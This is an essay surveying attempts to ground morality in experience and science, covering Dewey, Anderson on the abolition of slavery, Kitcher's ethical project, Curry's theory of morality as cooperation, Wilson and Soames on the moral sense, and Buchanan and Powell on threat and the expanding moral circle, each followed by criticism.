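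The Claremont Review of Books called the historical discussion in Hunter and Nedelisky's *Science and the Good* interesting but unreliable, and David Wiebe (2019), in *A Materialist Response to Hunter and Nedelisky's Science and the Good*, defended materialism against the book. John Bombaro, reviewing it in Modern Reformation, agreed that nobody had produced a convincing materialist account of morality, but complained that Hunter and Nedelisky caricature their opponents as "tragic" and never analyse what "the good" is. Nedelisky (2021), in *A Discussion of “Science and the Good”*, answered that Bombaro had largely misunderstood the book. The complaint about "the good" is still reasonable. Harris at least says what he takes goodness to be, so readers can test his proposal against cases such as the five people and the experience machine.

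## Morality as a way of solving problems of living together, 1908 to the present

Harris decided that morality is about well-being before any research began. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people could learn from experience what to aim at as well as how to get it. In *Ethics*, a textbook he published with James Hayden Tufts in 1908 and heavily revised in 1932, and in several other books, Dewey treated moral principles as hypotheses that people test by living according to them. He thought that hardly anyone had taken up Hume's proposal to bring the experimental method into moral subjects. In a 1930 foreword, quoted in Welchman's *Dewey’s moral philosophy*, Dewey said that, with one reservation, his *Human Nature and Conduct* could be described as "continuing the tradition of David Hume".

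### Dewey's hypotheses

Dewey thought people start to deliberate when a habit stops working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman who finds that ice cream makes her ill. She could give it up, take pills or buy lactose-free ice cream. She imagines what each would be like, chooses the lactose-free kind, and finds out whether she likes it as much as she expected. If not, she revises her judgment. Dewey thought moral judgments work in much the same way, as predictions that people will value the results of acting on them.

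The usual objection is that experiments of this kind test only the means to an end, and that the end itself must come from somewhere else. Dewey replied that people do not know whether an end is worth having until they know what achieving it involves. Suppose a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow, her balance is poor, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. Learning what it would take to reach the lake has given her good reason to abandon that aim.

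She gives it up because she doesn't want to be injured, so she is still relying on something she values. Dewey accepted that people must take some values for granted whenever they deliberate, but he held that they can question those values on another occasion. This is a realistic account of how people change their minds, and it answers the complaint that no one can learn anything about ends from experience.

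A cruel man who tries cruelty and enjoys it as much as he predicted is a harder case. Dewey answered that people should judge by the widest consequences for everyone, and that the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies would desire. The cruel man fails this test, but the requirement to consider everyone does not come from his experiment, which went well for him.

### What abolition tested

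The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote the encyclopedia's article on Dewey, uses the abolition of slavery as an example of a moral experiment. American slaveholders claimed that their slaves were content and better off than wage workers in the North. In the Prindle Institute podcast episode *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not stream south asking to be enslaved.

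The slaveholders' claim was descriptive, and the evidence refutes it. In the 1850s several Southern states passed laws that allowed free Black people to choose a master, and very few did, though entering slavery was easy. A defender of slavery might have replied that few slaves ran away, since the 1850 census counted about 1,000 fugitives in a slave population of 3.2 million. But runaways risked being hunted with dogs, whipped and sold away from their families.

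Emancipation was a larger test. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, the minister responsible called it a "mighty experiment", and much of the debate was about whether freed people would work for wages. In Jamaica, average sugar production between 1839 and 1846 was about half that of the decade before abolition, partly because many freed people left the plantations to farm for themselves. In Barbados, which had little spare land, production rose slightly. Planters and many British politicians considered Jamaica a failure, but families who now grew their own food without an overseer had good reason to disagree.

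So the results depend on who decides what to measure. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that experiments in living are more likely to correct moral bias if everyone affected can help to design and interpret them. She finds that in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people disputed the terms of their labour and won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. This is a better method than letting planters alone judge the results. It also relies on a moral principle, which Anderson states openly, that right and wrong depend on the rules everyone could agree to live by. If so, mass resistance to slavery is strong evidence that slavery is wrong. A planter who thought that only the consent of white men mattered could accept all of her facts and reject her conclusion.

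Anderson also recommends looking for bias in the people who make moral judgments. Condorcet argued that women should have equal rights immediately because their rights were being violated. He thought slaves' rights were being violated too, but to protect the economy and the owners' fortunes, he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept many people enslaved for decades. Anderson compares methods for correcting such bias to the double-blind trials that stop doctors from seeing what they hope to see. These methods make a conclusion more reliable but do not guarantee that it is true.

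*Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) argues that we can recognise moral progress without assuming the answer we prefer. If a society changed its rules by reducing bias or learning from experiments, we have a reason to think the new rules are better. This test largely works in Condorcet's case, because he broke his own principle. But a slaveholder could claim that pity biased the abolitionists. To reject that claim, we have to judge that pity for a slave helps people see what matters and that an owner's financial interest does not.

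Whether learning of any kind ended slavery is also a historical question. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) examines the popular idea that moral progress happens when many people reason their way out of inconsistent beliefs. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell had supported this idea with experiments on trolley cases, in which volunteers judged pushing a man to his death and hitting a switch. Volunteers who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. Rehren and Blunden reply that this result has other possible explanations, and that trolley cases reveal little about how people come to accept equality. Their doubts fit Anderson's view that argument alone seldom moves the powerful. But her own explanation also needs evidence, and the effects of experience are hard to separate from those of war, which ended slavery in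 both Haiti and the United States.

### Kitcher's ethical project

Dewey said little about how people came to have moral rules. Kitcher, who had attacked Wilson's attempt to derive moral principles from biology, set out his own account in *The Ethical Project* (2011) and summarised it in *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012). He begins with psychological altruism, which he defines as adjusting one's wishes, feelings and intentions to fit those one perceives in others, without expecting to gain by it. Chimpanzees and bonobos show some of this, and Kitcher thinks our ancestors did too, because weaker animals survived better if they formed alliances.

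Their altruism was limited. An animal that shares food with an ally on one day may ignore the same ally on the next if there is something tempting to eat. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures. Chimpanzees repair the damage with long sessions of grooming, which takes up time and limits the size of their groups. Kitcher thinks humans found a better method:

1. People learned to stop themselves from doing things that usually caused trouble, at first out of fear of the consequences.
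2. Once they had language, members of small bands discussed which kinds of behaviour to forbid or require. The earliest rules probably told them to share and not to use violence.
3. Bands taught these rules to their children and reinforced them with pride, solidarity, and fear of spirits who could see what nobody else saw.
4. Bands whose rules worked well grew or were imitated. Those that traded with their neighbours extended some protection to outsiders.

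Kitcher estimates that this began at least 50,000 years ago. He claims to have evidence for only part of the story, and he offers the rest to show how morality *could* have arisen without divine revelation or a special faculty for perceiving moral truths.

On this account, morality is a kind of social technology, and it makes progress when it does its job better. Kitcher gives the example of an ancient law under which a man who killed another man's child had his own child put to death. Later laws punished the killer. Kitcher also discusses the Quaker John Woolman, an early opponent of slavery in colonial America. Woolman wrote in his journal that he felt uneasy when his employer asked him to write a bill of sale for a slave. He wrote the bill, regretted it, and spent years arguing with other Quakers about Christian duty. Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays began when he saw a screen glow,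 but Kitcher finds no comparable observation in Woolman's journal, and thousands of Woolman's contemporaries had seen the same things he had. Kitcher concludes that Woolman reopened a conversation about how to live together.

Kitcher therefore defines moral truth by progress. A moral claim is true if people would keep it indefinitely as their code continued to improve.

Wilson's sociobiology explained the content of morality largely by inherited biases, whereas Kitcher thinks people worked most of it out and passed it on by teaching. Kitcher's standard is how well people respond to one another's needs, rather than the survival of human genes, which was Wilson's cardinal value. Wilson also wanted biologists to take over ethics for a time. Kitcher says of ethics that "there are no experts here, and there never have been any", so a philosopher or a biologist can only make proposals for others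 to discuss.

### Why an old function should bind anyone

Several critics replied in a 2012 issue of the journal *Analyse & Kritik*. In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues doubt that early humans needed to agree on rules, since game theorists have shown that conventions can emerge from repeated encounters without discussion. Kitcher (2012) replies in *Afterthoughts* that he wanted to explain thinking about rules and applying them, which is not the same as behaving well. This is a good answer, although it doesn't show that campfire discussions produced the rules.

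The objection about authority is more serious. Feathers probably evolved first for warmth or display, but nobody thinks birds ought to use them for that instead of flying. Even if morality arose to repair altruism failures, people today may reasonably want it to do something else. Kitcher answers in *The Ethical Project* that nobody makes moral decisions from facts alone. Everyone grows up with some moral code and reasons about how to change it, so he does not try to derive an "ought" from prehistory. If that is his view, history has the second of the four roles he once listed for biology, supplying facts to people who already have moral principles. A person who cares nothing for those principles will not find a reason to adopt them in Kitcher's history.

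Morality's functions can also conflict. As societies grew, specialisation allowed more varied lives and more secure supplies of food, but it also produced ranks, and with them new failures to respond to the poor and weak. Kitcher proposes a return to morality's original function on a larger scale, so that everyone has a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life. He defends this partly on the grounds that the proposal's parts fit together and continue what humans have long been doing. O'Connor and colleagues reply that many unattractive codes are coherent too, and that the age of a practice may explain why it is hard to abandon without being a reason to keep it. They seem to be right. Most people will like Kitcher's proposal because they already care about equality.

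Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, argues that Kitcher gives two accounts of the original function of ethics. Sometimes it is to repair altruism failures to avoid the trouble they cause, and sometimes it is to repair them whether or not they cause trouble. On the first account, a society that terrifies its slaves into obedience may do as well as one that frees them. To explain why freeing them is better, Kitcher needs the second account, which is much closer to a moral principle than to a finding about early humans.

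Braddock and Rosenberg's *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?* (2012) questions whether long-term progress is likely enough for Kitcher's purposes. This is a problem for his definition of truth, because if a society improved for a thousand years and then collapsed, we could not tell which of its principles would have lasted.

### Progress as a better conversation

Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) relies much less on prehistory. It describes moral progress as solving problems, as a doctor makes progress by curing an illness without any idea of perfect health. A moral problem often comes to light when someone complains about how others treat them. To decide whether the complaint is justified, Kitcher imagines a discussion among everyone affected, who rely on the best available information and try to find an outcome that all can tolerate. He thinks real societies should set up institutions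 that come as close to this as they can. He is especially concerned that people with power may refuse to listen, and that people who suffer may have come to accept their position as natural.

Kitcher's method avoids the question of why an old function should bind anyone, and it describes the abolition debate well. Slaves complained for centuries in societies that excluded them from the discussion. But the method cannot refute an aristocrat who rejects its first requirement, that everyone affected deserves a hearing.

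Kitcher calls his view democratic contractualism. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) uses it to examine whether following a good method could itself be progress, as well as lead to it. The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi goes further, defining progress as a process in which a society learns from its experience and avoids certain kinds of regression, without describing the result it should reach. Jaeggi does this to avoid judging other cultures by a European ideal. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, argues against relying on procedure alone. One difficulty for such theories is that a fair and well-informed discussion might still end in a terrible decision. If we can recognise that it is terrible, we have some standard besides the procedure. If we can't, then whatever the discussion concludes is right, which is hard to believe.

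### Seven kinds of cooperation

Dewey, Anderson and Kitcher all think that morality helps people to live together. Oliver Scott Curry, then a researcher at Oxford, turned this idea into a theory that anthropologists could test. Curry argues that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and that game theory and biology can tell us what those problems are. His list has seven:

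| Problem | What people should approve of, if the theory is right |
|---|---|
| Caring for relatives | Helping one's family |
| Working together for a shared benefit | Loyalty to one's group |
| Exchanging help over time | Returning favours |
| Settling conflict by showing strength | Bravery |
| Settling conflict by giving way | Deference to superiors |
| Dividing something that several people want | Fair shares |
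| Deciding who keeps what | Respect for other people's property |

Deference and respect for property count as cooperation because they can leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two equally strong people want a fishing spot worth 4 to each, and whoever loses a fight suffers an injury worth −10. If they always fight, each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3. If the newcomer always gives way to whoever was there first, and each is first half the time, each can expect 4/2 = 2. The newcomer has no reason to break the rule, since fighting yields −3 and leaving yields 0.

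But the opposite rule, that the first person must hand over the spot to the newcomer, also gives each of them 2, and anyone who breaks it loses just as much. So the calculation shows why a group would benefit from having a rule, but not which rule is right or what people may own.

In 2019 Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse published a test of the theory. They took 60 societies from a standard anthropological sample chosen to represent the world's cultures, and searched more than 600 ethnographic sources for passages about ethics, totalling over 600,000 words. Coders looked for the seven kinds of behaviour and noted whether people considered them good or bad. In 961 of the 962 judgments they found, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where a source reported that openly stealing from others could be admirable because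 it showed that a man was not afraid of them. The researchers found most of the seven in most of the societies and in every region of the world.

In a 2024 follow-up, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry added 196 societies, for a total of 256. This time they used a computer to count words associated with each kind of cooperation. They again found most of the seven kinds in most societies, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food. The computer's results agreed fairly well with the earlier hand coding.

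This is good evidence that people nearly everywhere approve of these things, but it has limits. Most ethnographers were outsiders who wrote up what they found notable, often after talking mainly to men or to leaders. Counting words is a crude way to tell whether a passage praises a chief's generosity or complains that he lacks it. The studies also show only that people moralise cooperation, whereas Curry claims that morality consists of cooperation. Many societies have strict moral rules about food, sex and the treatment of corpses, and to support that larger claim, a study would have to show that these rules are about cooperation or are not moral.

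Even if every society approved of all seven, this would not show that the seven are right, since the same pressures may have produced the same opinion everywhere. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. If people would approve of deference whether or not it was right, then the agreement of 256 societies is no better evidence that it is right than the agreement of one. The agreement would be better evidence on a theory such as Copp's, which holds that moral truths depend on what societies need, because a rule found in every society is probably one that societies need. But Copp's theory would still need a philosophical defense.

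The list also cannot settle conflicts between its own items. When a free woman in Maryland hid her runaway brother, she was helping her family, but her neighbours could accuse her of stealing property and defying her superiors. Slaveholders routinely relied on the rules about property and deference. Many societies that kept slaves approved of both, so Curry's evidence gives her no reason to put her brother first.

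### James Q. Wilson's moral sense

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Moral Sense* (1993) that people can have empirical knowledge of morality. Soames's *Is There a Social Science of Morality?* sets out the argument and defends much of it. Wilson thought that natural selection had made humans extremely sociable because their children need care for so long. In a family, a child learns to love others and to play fair, and comes to feel uneasy about breaking rules even if nobody is watching. The virtues of sympathy, fairness, self-control and duty develop from this.

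Part of Wilson's evidence concerned people in whom these attachments were missing or unusually strong. Psychopaths show little fear before a painful shock they know is coming, and they lie and injure without remorse. American airmen imprisoned in Hanoi resisted torture out of loyalty to comrades they could contact only by tapping coded messages through the walls. Wilson also cited studies in which people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust had been especially close to their parents. These studies rely on childhood memories, and rescuers may remember their parents more warmly because of what they went on to do.

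Soames, an American philosopher of language, argues that Kant and many later philosophers set the standard too high when they required a moral fact to give a reason to every possible rational being. A perfectly selfish calculator would have no reason to care that a lie harms someone else. But people want a morality for normal human beings, who do care about others and cannot easily stop. Soames suggests that people ought to do whatever they have most reason to do, and that they have a reason to do whatever would advance their ends and interests, including their concern for others. Psychologists can study those ends, and their findings would then be evidence about what people ought to do, just as a doctor's findings are evidence about what a patient ought to eat. Soames does not claim, however, that Wilson deduced an "ought" from an "is".

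This is the clearest recent defence of the view that psychology can supply moral knowledge. It resembles Railton's theory and depends on a similar premise, that what a person ought to do is fixed by what they care about. Soames sees the main difficulty himself, which is that people care most about their family and friends. If someone lives in a society that recognises no duties to outsiders, and treating outsiders fairly would not serve anything they care about, then on Soames's theory we cannot say that they ought to do it. He finds that conclusion unattractive but does not think Wilson's theory has a good alternative.

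Wilson gave a historical explanation of how wider moral concern arose. From about AD 300, he argued, marriage in northern and western Europe gradually came to depend on the couple's consent instead of the clan's decision. Small families farmed their own land, and English courts settled many property disputes in ways that strengthened individual rights. Wilson thought these changes prepared people to accept the Enlightenment's claims about the rights of man. Even if he was right, England became a leading slave-trading nation, so individual rights at home did not quickly lead to concern for outsiders. A history of how people came to believe in universal rights also does not show that those who lacked the belief were mistaken.

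Soames concludes that the moral sense is only a foundation, and that people must also negotiate agreements about how to live together in light of what they learn about themselves. His position is close to Kitcher's view of ethics as a conversation, but he is more confident that human nature limits what people could agree to.

### Threat and the moral circle

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that the evolutionary history of human sympathy does not mean that concern for outsiders must be weak. Water fleas that detect the chemical traces of predators grow protective spines, while genetically identical fleas in safe water do not. Buchanan and Powell think attitudes to outsiders likewise harden under threats such as disease and soften in safer conditions, when institutions and argument have a chance to persuade people. If so, the growth of concern for foreigners,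 minorities and animals did not require a change in human nature and can be reversed.

The evidence is better for some threats than for others. In 2016 a team led by the psychologist Joshua Tybur reported that, among 11,501 people in 30 countries, those living where infectious disease was more common tended to hold more traditional views about how members of their own society should behave. Disease was less strongly related to support for keeping social groups apart, the attitude that matters most for Buchanan and Powell. People in poor, unhealthy countries differ from others in many ways besides exposure to disease, so comparisons between countries are weak evidence about causes.

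Buchanan and Powell think there are several kinds of moral progress, and do not reduce it to inclusion or, as Kitcher did in 2011, to better performance of a function. They also think people should be wary of any fixed list of kinds, because they may be wrong about what morality requires. Grilo (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, reposts Rafael Ruiz's summary of a July 2026 paper that also defends a pluralist account. Such accounts can recognise more kinds of improvement, such as when Europeans stopped admiring duels, which did not require including anyone new. But anyone who lists several kinds of progress has to decide what to do when they conflict, as Kitcher had to do with functions.

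If Buchanan and Powell are right, someone who already values inclusion can draw practical conclusions. A government that wants its citizens to accept refugees has a reason to control disease, protect wages and housing, and correct false rumours about crime, rather than rely on moral appeals alone. It should also expect support to fall in a recession. People who value exclusion can use the same knowledge, and they can have it without a theory of evolution. In occupied Poland, Nazi officials put up posters that linked Jews with lice and typhus.
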